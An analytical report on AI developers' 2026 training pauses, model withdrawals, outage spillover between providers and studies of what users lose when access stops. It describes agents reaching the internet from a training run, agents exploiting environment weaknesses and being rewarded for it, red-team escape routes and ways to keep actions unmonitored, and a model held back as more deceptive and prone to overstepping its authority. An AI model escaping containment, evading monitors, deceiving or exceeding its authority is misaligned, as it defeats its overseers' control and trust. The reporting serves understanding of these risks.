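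Better barriers alone might not have been enough, because the training may have been part of the problem. Axios reports that in one run, agents increasingly looked for weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and sometimes earned rewards for it. More of the same training could have strengthened this behavior.

Sam Altman presented the pause as keeping a promise to step in when models improve faster than OpenAI can make them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. He said OpenAI would act on its own while seeking common industry standards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

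OpenAI kept working on products for customers during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The slowdown therefore delayed a new model for customers, but they could still use the older ones.

### One gap and many training runs

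On September 20, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the internet when it should not have. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgment.

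OpenAI's August rules expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert had top priority, the run continued about two hours longer than the rules allowed.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's incident report, in which the company called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. OpenAI still paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools.

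OpenAI explained this broad response by referring to its safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the work was safe enough to do. In it, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring had worked, but the model could reach the internet. Other runs evidently relied on the same network restrictions, so OpenAI could no longer make that argument for them either.

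Suppose a developer has 30 training runs, and any barrier between a run and the internet has a 1% chance of containing a hole. If engineers built each barrier separately and find a hole in one, each of the other 29 runs still has only a 1% chance of being exposed. If all 30 runs share one barrier, a hole in it exposes all of them, even those whose agents have never tried to get out. The developer then has to stop every run or accept that agents in any of them could get out through the same hole.

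A shared safeguard can therefore be a common cause of correlated withdrawal. Unlike a flood in a data center, which destroys the machines, a safeguard failure leaves them working but removes the developer's reason for believing they are safe to use. Google was in a similar position in 2025 when it told Drift's customers to treat every token Drift held as stolen, because it could no longer trust the place where Drift kept them.

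OpenAI would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. It decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet, even though the reward system had correctly penalized what the model did. TechSpot reports that OpenAI planned a new training run with further changes to improve the model's behavior.

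OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the paused models on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce this until October 23. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and some of these let them reach the internet. OpenAI found no easy route that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

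These results are a good argument for the broad pause. If OpenAI had closed only the original gap and restarted the other runs the next day, those runs would have relied on barriers that still had other holes. The search also helped people outside OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's developers then released corrected versions.

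However, OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and seems to have decided for itself that it had met them. On October 22, the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored, which would have undermined the safety case's other assumption. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the fixes.

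### What customers lost

OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models in the September pause. It had planned to release the model in October but held it back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. It also sometimes continued a task without asking the user, or used outside tools when that might be unsafe (thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the article). It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within bounds.

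| Decision | What stopped | For how long | What customers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face intrusion | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Until OpenAI cleared each project | Nothing they were using |
| August pause | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | An earlier GPT-6 Astra |
| September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | Possibly earlier versions of future models |
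| GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned release | Permanently, for this version | An upgrade due in October |

Holding back GPT-6.1 was the clearest loss for customers, who would have had the model within weeks. But no product depended on it yet, and OpenAI hoped to train later GPT-6 models from the same base. The decision was also easier to limit to one model because the fault was in the model itself. A fault in a shared barrier would have been a reason to stop everything behind it.

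Customers gained models during the September pause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the week before it canceled GPT-6.1 and said more were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Only OpenAI's own researchers lost access to something they were using.

OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan that month for a reason unrelated to safety. Heavy use of Astra had strained its supply of computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Existing subscribers kept their service.

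### Whether rivals stopped too

OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to search records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic found, and disclosed the same month, that Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. This review is not evidence that Anthropic imitated a pause.

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, the day OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 and while OpenAI's training pause was still in force, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

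A release is weak evidence about whether a company paused training, though. OpenAI released two models while it was holding back work on stronger ones, and a rival could have done the same. Outsiders also rarely learn of a pause unless the company announces it. The launches show that OpenAI's caution did not stop Anthropic from selling new models, but they don't show whether Anthropic, Google or Meta paused any research or, if they did, whether OpenAI's incidents were the reason.

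A rival had good reason to check its own systems after September 20 but less reason to stop work, because the gap was in OpenAI's network. Rivals would have more reason to stop if several developers relied on the same supplier for their safeguards. According to a headline listed in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, "misconfigurations" from one testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If each company had stopped using such a supplier's test systems until it had checked them, their tests would have stopped at the same time even if no company was copying another.

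At a staff meeting reported on September 11, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, and he endorsed Dario Amodei's call that month to slow development. An agreement among competitors raises the same antitrust problem as joint action against distillers, and TechSpot reports that support for Amodei's call had already helped trigger a lawsuit. The blogger thezvi therefore suggested that Anthropic, without announcing any commitment, hold back its next top models until the end of the year unless OpenAI or another developer caught up. That would have been deliberate imitation, but outsiders would have struggled to tell it from an ordinary gap between releases.

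### Whether OpenAI would pause a product in wide use

Pauses that disrupt little are believable because a developer can repeat them. If stopping a training run upsets no customers, the company can do it on thin evidence and restart if the alarm was false. OpenAI's record in the summer of 2026 fits this. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a pause that came before the company announced its August slowdown. OpenAI suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model behaved unexpectedly, and later restored limited access. In September, it stopped its most capable models for 11 days over an incident it considered fairly mild.

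These pauses cost OpenAI money. The company wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. A pause also gives rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. But OpenAI was short of computing power for customers in September, so if any of the idle research machines could serve them, the revenue may have offset part of the pause's cost.

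Pausing a model that thousands of companies had built into their products would have very different consequences. The Hugging Face intrusion provides limited evidence of this, because one of the two models involved was already on sale. OpenAI deactivated the research model, which had no customers, and kept selling GPT-5.6. There were sound reasons to treat them differently, since the research model had done most of the damage and OpenAI had lowered the safeguards for the test. ITPro also notes that the incidents with OpenAI's agents came largely from internal evaluations rather than customers' use. The intrusion never led OpenAI to withdraw a product people were paying for, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI put sales first.

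The GPT-6.1 decision is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned product the day before its annual developer conference. But according to thezvi, Altman described it on CNBC as part of the normal course of business, and customers still had GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic faced the harder choice in June because customers were already using Fable 5, and it kept the model online until it received a binding order.

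OpenAI's pauses are therefore good evidence that it will stop research again when it finds a gap in its safeguards, but weak evidence that it would withdraw a popular model for the same reason. Applying the reasoning behind the September pause to public products would be much more disruptive. If several products relied on one faulty safeguard, OpenAI would have to consider withdrawing them all at once, and acting too slowly or too hastily would affect customers. In September, stopping a single training run with no customers took two and a half hours.

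## How one withdrawal can cause others

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 do not seem to have led any rival to stop. But one provider's withdrawal can still lead to others, either because its displaced traffic overloads other providers or because they copy its decision. Two small models, in which all the numbers are invented, show what each of these effects depends on.

### When displaced users overload the next provider

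Suppose providers A, B and C can each handle 100 requests a second and normally receive 80, 60 and 70. Then A withdraws. Half of its demand goes away, and the other half splits evenly between B and C. B now receives 80 requests a second and C receives 90, so both keep working.

However, providers tend to answer more slowly as they near capacity, and software often resends a request if the answer is late. If every moved request arrives twice, B and C each receive 40 extra requests a second instead of 20.

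| Provider | Capacity | Usual load | Load if moved requests arrive once | Load if they arrive twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 70 | 90 | 110 |

B is exactly at capacity, and C fails only because of repeated requests. Not counting repeats, C had been receiving 90 requests a second, 70 from its own users and 20 from A's. If half of that demand now goes to B, B receives 125 requests a second and fails even if no one repeats a request.

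In general, a provider fails when

m × s × r × D > K − L

D is the lost provider's load, m is the fraction of it that moves, s is the share of the moved demand that reaches this provider, and r is the number of times each moved request arrives. K is this provider's capacity and L is its usual load, so K − L is its spare capacity. C receives an extra load of 20r and has 30 to spare, so it fails once r exceeds 1.5. B receives the same extra load but has 40 to spare, so it doesn't fail until r exceeds 2.

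This is optimistic, because C's own customers will also repeat their requests when answers slow down. If they do, an average of just over 1.1 attempts per request is enough to overload C.

Providers do not publish their loads or capacities, and evidence about the other values is scattered. The fraction that moves depends on whether users have another provider to switch to. *Beyond Code* (2025) suggests that few Italian programmers moved to GitHub Copilot when a ban cut them off from ChatGPT in 2023. It notes that no other general-purpose model was publicly available then. The fraction is probably much higher now, since about half of the American businesses that pay for AI in Ramp's data already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI.

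OpenAI's standard Python library retries a failed request twice by default (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *Cancellation Is Not Enough*), so a single request can be sent up to three times (r = 3). But by default the library waits up to ten minutes without receiving any data before it times out, so a mild slowdown would not trigger many retries.

### Why an overload can outlast its cause

Once C has failed, it may stay down even after A comes back. Bronson and colleagues described this kind of collapse in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). In a metastable failure, an event overloads a system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the event ends.

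According to *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), a system will always recover from such an overload if its usual load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply its work. If software sends each request up to three times, C is sure to recover only if its usual load is below about 33 requests a second, but its usual load is 70. With every request arriving three times, C's customers alone would send it 210 a second, so it would stay overloaded even after A returned.

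A system loaded above the safe level can collapse, depending on the size and length of the surge. Companies knowingly run above that level because idle machines are expensive.

Retries can keep a server overloaded after a surge ends, even when normal demand is only half its capacity. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Clients gave up after five seconds and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the server stayed overloaded for the remaining half hour of the simulation. Its queue held up to 150 requests, or 15 seconds of work, so the client had usually stopped waiting by the time the server reached its request. With a queue limited to 35 requests, or 3.5 seconds of work, the server recovered.

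Zhang and Wang found the same effect in a small, real language model running on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Requests arrived at 60% of the chip's capacity, except during a 107-second surge, when they arrived at 2.7 times capacity. Clients waited two minutes for an answer and made up to four attempts, which raised the load from 60% of capacity to 240%. None of the requests that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge got an answer in time. When clients did not retry, service returned within eight to nine minutes.

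Service still did not recover when Zhang and Wang made the system drop any request whose client had given up. Retries spent nearly all of their two minutes in the queue, so the chip had typically just begun processing the prompt when the client gave up. Between 79% and 85% of the chip's work on prompts went to requests that the system later dropped.

Limiting retries restored service, but about half of the requests from the surge never got an answer. When the researchers instead attached each retry to the original request, which was still running, every client got an answer, though some got it late.

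All three models that Zhang and Wang tested recovered from smaller surges, such as one at 1.5 times capacity, despite the retries. The collapses came when the backlog neared or exceeded the two minutes that clients would wait. In the invented example, C receives 10 requests a second more than it can handle, so a two-minute backlog would take 20 minutes to build up. Its engineers might have time to start turning requests away.

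AI agents can keep a system overloaded without any retries. An agent sends its whole conversation with each request, and the provider temporarily stores, or caches, the parts it has already processed to avoid repeating the work. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions and doubled the number of new arrivals for ten minutes. Over the next hour, useful output fell by about 88%, from 138 sessions to 17.

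The extra sessions had pushed one another's conversations out of the cache. The system had to process those conversations again, which made every session last longer and kept the cache full. In a similar run, the researchers forcibly ended the extra sessions, and service recovered within two minutes. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports a related collapse and finds that suspending work in progress ends the collapse far more reliably than turning away new work.

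These results make spare capacity harder to judge. Before the surge, Lu and colleagues' system was using a twelfth of its capacity for processing prompts, so an engineer would have seen plenty of room. Displaced agents may also need more computation than ordinary customers. The typical prompt in the recordings had 25,600 tokens, 98% of which had appeared in the agent's previous request. Provider A would have had most of the prompt in its cache, but provider B would presumably have to process all of it when the agent first arrived.

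Metastable failures have also happened at large providers, which have many more machines than these experiments used and probably better defenses. Huang and colleagues identified 22 such failures at 11 organizations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and retries sustained more than half of them. At least four of Amazon's 15 major cloud outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures.

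*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) is the closest experiment to a test of spillover between AI companies. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, which sells software for switching between providers. They simulated failures at one provider during 100 simultaneous conversations and sent the requests to another. Their software retried at fixed intervals, exceeded the fallback provider's rate limit and kept itself locked out. Lengthening the wait after each failure and partly randomizing it solved the problem. Since a rate limit applies to one customer, a company could lose its fallback in this way even if the fallback provider had many spare machines.

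### ChatGPT's outages in June 2024

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT was down from 11:49 p.m. Pacific Time on June 3, 2024, to 4:10 a.m. on June 4, and again from 7:14 to 10:07 that morning. During the second outage, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity also failed. TechCrunch's *AI apocalypse?* suggested that people who could not use ChatGPT might have overloaded Claude and Perplexity.

A message that a site is over capacity may not be good evidence of spillover, because the site may display it simply when something has broken. Perplexity's site showed such a message, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*, but so did ChatGPT's, and OpenAI later traced ChatGPT's failure to a database that its own software had flooded with traffic. Claude's error message concerned the display of its web page and did not mention demand.

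Users displaced from ChatGPT may have overloaded the other services, particularly Perplexity, but nobody has shown that this happened, and the timing is also inconclusive. Claude was back by 9:10 a.m. and Perplexity at about the same time, nearly an hour before ChatGPT, when displaced users still needed an alternative. TechCrunch's account also implies that both rivals had kept working through ChatGPT's overnight outage, which was longer and covered the European morning. However, more Americans were awake for the second outage, so it could have displaced more people at once. Neither Anthropic nor Perplexity had explained its failure when Tech Newsday published its report.

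OpenAI recovered by blocking all traffic to ChatGPT until it had a working database. Blocking traffic is a standard way to end an overload, but it can make a spillover worse because it gives every remaining user a reason to go elsewhere.

The register of AI outages that Wu (2026) compiled in *AIDA* covers January 2025 to October 2026. Disruptions to developers' services that lasted between one and 24 hours totalled 887 hours for OpenAI and 838 for Anthropic. If the two companies' disruptions were unrelated, they would be expected to overlap for about 46 hours over those 22 months. Many of these disruptions affected only some models or tools, which is also true of many outages that make headlines.

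Wu attributes 19% of the disruptions with a stated cause to overload. But 95% of the companies' status reports give no cause, and knowing that a service was overloaded does not show where the extra users came from.

### Claude's surge in March 2026

On February 27, 2026, the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. Some ChatGPT users left in protest. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day, according to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal with US Department of War* (2026), and Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store.

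Claude's website and apps failed on the morning of Monday, March 2. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* reports that Anthropic blamed the surge in use. In the statement that Carrier Management (2026) quotes, however, Anthropic thanked users for their patience while it worked on a fix and experienced "unprecedented demand", but did not explicitly say that demand caused the failure.

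In its running log of the incident, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026), Anthropic wrote at 7:21 a.m. Eastern Time that the API was working and that the problems were with the website and with logging in and out. At 8:37 it added that some API functions were failing. Both outlets reported that businesses using Claude in their own software were mostly or entirely unaffected, but the log shows that this was only partly true.

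At least one outage that month had a cause other than demand. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026) attributes the one on March 11 to a database that slowed down after routine maintenance. But when Anthropic (2026) later announced a computing deal with Amazon, it acknowledged that consumer growth had affected "reliability and performance", especially at peak hours.

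The March episode is good evidence that fast growth in demand can strain a provider, and that some of the demand came from a rival's users. Not all of it did, since Claude had been growing quickly for months before the dispute. ChatGPT was working at the time, and its users left by choice over several days, so this was not a case of one outage causing another. After a sudden shutdown, a similar number of users might arrive within minutes.

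### When one exit makes the next more attractive

A provider with working machines and room to spare may still decide to leave because others have. Suppose that staying in the market is worth 4 to a provider. Each rival's exit makes the remaining providers look more reckless, which adds 3 to their legal and reputational exposure. It also sends them customers worth 1. After k exits, staying is worth

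4 + k − 3k = 4 − 2k

Now reverse the two effects, so that each exit adds 1 to exposure and 3 to sales. Staying is then worth 4 + 2k.

| Rivals that have left | Value of staying if exposure grows faster | Value of staying if sales grow faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | −2 | 10 |

Each exit increases both the exposure and the sales of the remaining providers. If exposure grows faster, a provider stays after one exit, is indifferent after two and leaves after three. If sales grow faster, each exit gives the remaining providers a stronger reason to stay. The size of the market does not determine which happens.

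Whether one provider's exit leads others to withdraw should depend heavily on why it left. If its own data center flooded, rivals gain customers and have no new reason to worry. But if a court held it liable for something all providers do, rivals' legal exposure could rise much faster than their sales.

Real providers also differ in how much they value staying. Suppose five providers value it at −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each exit lowers the value for those remaining by 2. The provider at −1 leaves on its own. Its exit lowers the next provider's value from 1 to −1, so that provider leaves too, and the other three follow in turn for the same reason. If the second provider had started at 3 instead of 1, only the first would have left. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point about riots in 1978, arguing that two crowds with almost the same mix of people can behave very differently.

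The two mechanisms interact because a provider can sell to a departed rival's customers only if it has machines to serve them. Once its machines are fully used, another exit adds to its exposure but not to its sales. Each further exit would then subtract 3 instead of 2 in the first version of the model, and subtract 1 instead of adding 2 in the second. A shortage of computing power therefore weakens the main reason to stay when others leave.

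### Bank runs and information cascades

Economists have studied two situations in which some people's exits lead others to leave. In a bank run, withdrawals reduce what the remaining depositors get by staying, while exits in an information cascade change only what other people believe.

The standard theory of bank runs comes from a 1983 paper by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig. A bank lets depositors withdraw at any time, but it puts their money into long-term investments that pay less if it sells them early. It pays people in the order they arrive. If depositors expect one another to wait, only those who need cash withdraw, and the bank can pay them. If they expect a run, they all rush to withdraw before the money runs out, and the bank fails even though its investments were sound.

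The exit model has the same two outcomes if there are four identical providers and exposure grows faster than sales. A provider that expects the other three to stay values staying at 4, so it stays. If it expects all three to leave, it values staying at −2, so it leaves. If all four providers share the same expectation, it proves correct.

In a bank run, depositors compete for a single pool of money. Each withdrawal leaves less for the others, and the last depositors may lose their savings. An AI provider that withdraws takes nothing from its rivals and usually leaves them its customers, so the last provider still operating could make a large profit.

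Customers competing for an overloaded service resemble depositors in a bank run. A provider, like a bank, can sell more access than it could supply if everyone used it at once, and customers who reach a fallback service early get served. The main difference is that a bank permanently loses money when it sells investments early, whereas a provider has its full capacity again a second later. Diamond and Dybvig show that a bank can stop a run by suspending withdrawals. OpenAI did something similar in June 2024 when it blocked all traffic, and this kind of suspension does less lasting damage at a provider than at a bank.

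Deposit insurance can prevent a bank run, because depositors with a guarantee have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. The nearest equivalent for AI providers may be a clear official statement that it is lawful to keep providing service. The Pentagon's formal notice in March did something like this for the cloud providers that kept offering Claude, because it was much narrower than Hegseth's post.

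Abhijit Banerjee published a theory of herding in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a theory of information cascades the same year. Suppose several AI developers use the same technique, which is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time and withdraws its model if it thinks the technique is more likely to be dangerous than safe. They decide one after another, and each can see what earlier developers did but not their test results.

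Two developers get a result of "dangerous" and withdraw. The next one gets "safe", but it can infer the first two results from the withdrawals. Together, the three results imply a 70% chance of danger, so it ignores its own test and withdraws. Everyone after it knows that it would have withdrawn whatever its test showed, so they learn nothing new from its withdrawal. This leaves them in the same position, and they withdraw too. If ten developers withdrew this way, their decisions would rest on only two tests. If the technique is safe, there is a 9% chance that the first two tests are both wrong.

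This partly fits the worry about imitation, but AI providers usually know more than the people the theory describes. They can often examine the evidence themselves, as Apple and Google could by reading Parler's posts. They can also wait and run more tests. And when a government orders a rival to withdraw, the withdrawal is evidence about what the government will do rather than what the rival found.

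Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch emphasize. Since everyone is relying on very little evidence, one good public test can reverse the cascade. A developer that withdraws a model can therefore reduce needless imitation by publishing what it found, provided this would not help attackers.

### When customers leave first

Customers can make a provider more likely to withdraw by leaving it first. Suppose that a rival withdraws and a provider's customers, fearing that their own provider will be next, take away business worth 2. Staying is then worth 2 − 2k to the provider, which turns negative at the second exit instead of the third. This may happen even if each customer acts sensibly.

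Customers switching models matters most for a cloud provider that resells several developers' models. If its customers have already moved from one model to another on the same cloud, the provider loses little by dropping the model they left. Cloud providers could have dropped Anthropic's models for this reason during the Pentagon dispute if many more of its business customers had left.

### How the mechanisms fit the cases

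Experiments and past cloud outages provide direct evidence that overloads can sustain themselves. There is less real-world evidence for spillover, in which users leaving one provider overload another, and no confirmed case of one AI company's outage causing another's. After the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5, most displaced users could stay with Anthropic's older models, so rivals faced no obvious surge. On September 3, ChatGPT failed after Claude, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. The June 2024 outages are consistent with spillover but don't confirm it, and the March 2026 surge confirms only that users switching providers can add to the strain.

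The evidence for imitation comes mostly from other kinds of software. The most direct evidence that withdrawals spread between companies through either mechanism is the Gainsight case, in which several companies disconnected Gainsight after Salesforce did. Some of Parler's smaller suppliers probably followed the larger ones. The cloud providers that kept Claude fit the version of the model in which staying remains worthwhile. No developer in these cases withdrew an AI model that customers were using because another developer had withdrawn one.

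## What users lose when access stops: the measurements

Companies seldom publish their losses from interruptions, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who looked for the effects in public records. Interruptions are what economists call natural experiments, because users don't choose when they happen. People who take up AI may already be more skilled or motivated than those who don't, which makes it hard to tell what the AI contributes. *Beyond Code* points out that when access fails suddenly, everyone loses it at the same moment.

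Most of these studies find modest losses, but most of the interruptions lasted only hours.

### Writing programs and running them

Wu compared some of the 5,868 incidents in the AIDA register, which covers 30 providers, with activity on the Ethereum blockchain. This public ledger shows when someone releases a new program and every trade the program later makes.

Many of these programs are trading bots. Some do arbitrage, buying a token where it is cheap and selling it where the price is higher, all within one transaction. Others carry out "sandwich" attacks, in which they spot a customer's pending order, buy just before it and sell just after. Wu identified 8,997 addresses that ran such bots or released the programs behind them. An address is a digital key, so one firm may have several.

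For each of 650 days, Wu counted the addresses that released a new trading program. Wu then used a regression to relate this count to the hours of disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic on that day and the three days before, adjusting for weekday and month. The table shows the regression's estimates for an eight-hour disruption, and separate counts of trades made while a provider was down. A value of 1 is normal, and a range that includes 1 means there was no clear change.

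| What Wu counted | Compared with normal | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses releasing a new trading program, same day | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |
| Addresses releasing any lasting program, same day | 0.94 | 0.84 to 1.05 |
| Arbitrage trades during the disruption | 0.95 | 0.88 to 1.04 |
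| Sandwich trades during the disruption | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.03 |

If 100 addresses normally released a trading program each day, these ratios would give a total of 338 over four days instead of 400, about 15% lower. Some of the work was therefore only delayed. Wu explains the second dip by saying that a disruption delays programs at different stages. Those in final testing miss their release on the day of the disruption, and those still being written miss a release two days later.

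Traders released only about four new trading programs a day, though, so a fall of a third is one or two programs. The 15% loss is barely distinguishable from no loss. Eight hours is also longer than the average disruption in the register, which was 2.8 hours at Anthropic and 5.1 at OpenAI. For a three-hour disruption, the same equation gives a same-day fall of about 14%.

The same traders kept releasing other kinds of programs at close to the normal rate, which is the best evidence that AI was the reason. A fault in Ethereum or the internet should have delayed those programs too. The result also held when Wu accounted for cloud outages on the same day. But evidence from Base, a second blockchain, is mixed. The number of programs that traders released directly fell to 0.76 of normal during OpenAI's disruptions, but was normal two days after a long one. The number of traders releasing trading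 programs stayed normal during the disruptions, then fell to 0.88 of normal two days later.

One kind of running bot, the liquidation bot, did do less during disruptions. These bots repay part of a loan when the borrower's collateral loses too much value, and take some of the collateral at a discount. In Wu's main comparison, liquidations fell to a quarter of normal. Wu doesn't explain the drop, but liquidations come in bursts when prices move, so the disruptions may have happened to fall in quiet periods. In one comparison, liquidations were already low some hours before the disruptions began.

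### Why this may not apply to other products

The study is valuable because it covers both releases and trades. Releases fell while trading continued, which suggests that these traders use AI to build their bots rather than to run them. If Wu had seen only the trades, the obvious explanation would have been that the traders don't use AI.

Ethereum adds a batch of transactions every 12 seconds, and a successful trading bot decides within milliseconds. A request to a cloud model takes several seconds, so a bot that waited for the answer would lose the trade.

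A clinic's booking assistant is different because it sends every patient's message to a model, so it stops working as soon as the model becomes unavailable. GitLab's users likewise got errors as soon as they picked Fable 5. Belo was more like the traders, since its staff lost their tools but its app apparently kept working. The finding that bots kept trading therefore doesn't show that a product would keep working if it needs a model's answer while a customer waits.

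Workers may also keep some of what they learned from using AI. Wu cites a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months stayed faster when it went down.

### How often providers fail together

The register's totals allow a rough check of whether providers tend to fail at the same time, which Wu does not test directly. The register covers 17 developers of leading models. For 2,215 of 15,600 hours, or about one in seven, at least one of them was having a disruption that lasted between one and 24 hours.

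There were 668 such disruptions. At the register's average length of 3.6 hours, they add up to about 2,440 hours, so roughly 225 hours overlapped. If they had started at random times, the number of hours with at least one disruption would be about

15,600 × (1 − e^(−2,440/15,600)) ≈ 2,260

That is very close to the actual 2,215, so most of the overlap could be coincidence. But the calculation gives a minor fault at a small developer the same weight as a serious one at OpenAI, and a few important shared failures would hardly change the total.

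The disruptions show some sign of common causes. Of those with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud provider that the developer relied on, more than from any other source. Wu also examined 156 disruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic closely and found that 48 overlapped with trouble at another provider or in infrastructure such as clouds. Many of these overlaps must be chance too, because something in the register was failing so often.

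### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, citing privacy, and lifted the block late that month. Because the withdrawal was compelled and limited to one country, researchers could compare Italians with people in neighboring countries.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Among those who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by about half for two business days, then recovered. The usual chance was only 2.4%, so the absolute drop was small. Broader measures of output did not clearly change, and neither did the output of programmers who listed no organization.

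*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced their first paper, added Spain, raised the sample to more than 36,000 users and reached quite different results. It compared the four working days after the block with the same weekdays before it and found no significant overall change in output. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their changes.

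The block did seem to slow routine work. The chance that a user closed an "issue" (a logged bug or task) fell by about a third from a very low base. One possible explanation for why beginners benefited is that ChatGPT's code in 2023 was often wrong in ways they couldn't see. Another is that it distracted them. Models now write far better code, so a beginner who lost access today would be much less likely to benefit.

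The users in both papers also kept access to some AI tools. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's technology. Kreitmeir and Raschky add that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible, but both had launched only weeks earlier, so probably few Italians relied on them.

Many Italians bypassed the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Milan appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs, measured on an index from 0 to 100, were 52 points above the level that the 2023 paper predicted without a block. Over the week, they averaged 21 points above it. Use of Tor "bridges", hidden entry points to a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 10%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the early fall in finished programs reflected time spent looking for ways to regain access.

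Users could get around the block because OpenAI was still serving ChatGPT everywhere else. A VPN would not have helped Fable 5's users in June 2026, when Anthropic cut off access in every country.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, suggests that financial analysts lost more than programmers did. Software that detects AI-written text suggested that analysts in Italy used less AI during the block, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies more exposed to the technology had a stock market reaction about 9% worse than less exposed ones. That is surprisingly large for the loss of one chatbot, and investors may have feared a longer ban or wider regulation, so the figure is a poor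 measure of the work that companies lost that month.

### Stock trading when ChatGPT fails

Stock exchanges record trades to the millisecond, so their data is useful for measuring the effects of a two-hour outage. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023 and found that trading volume fell significantly.

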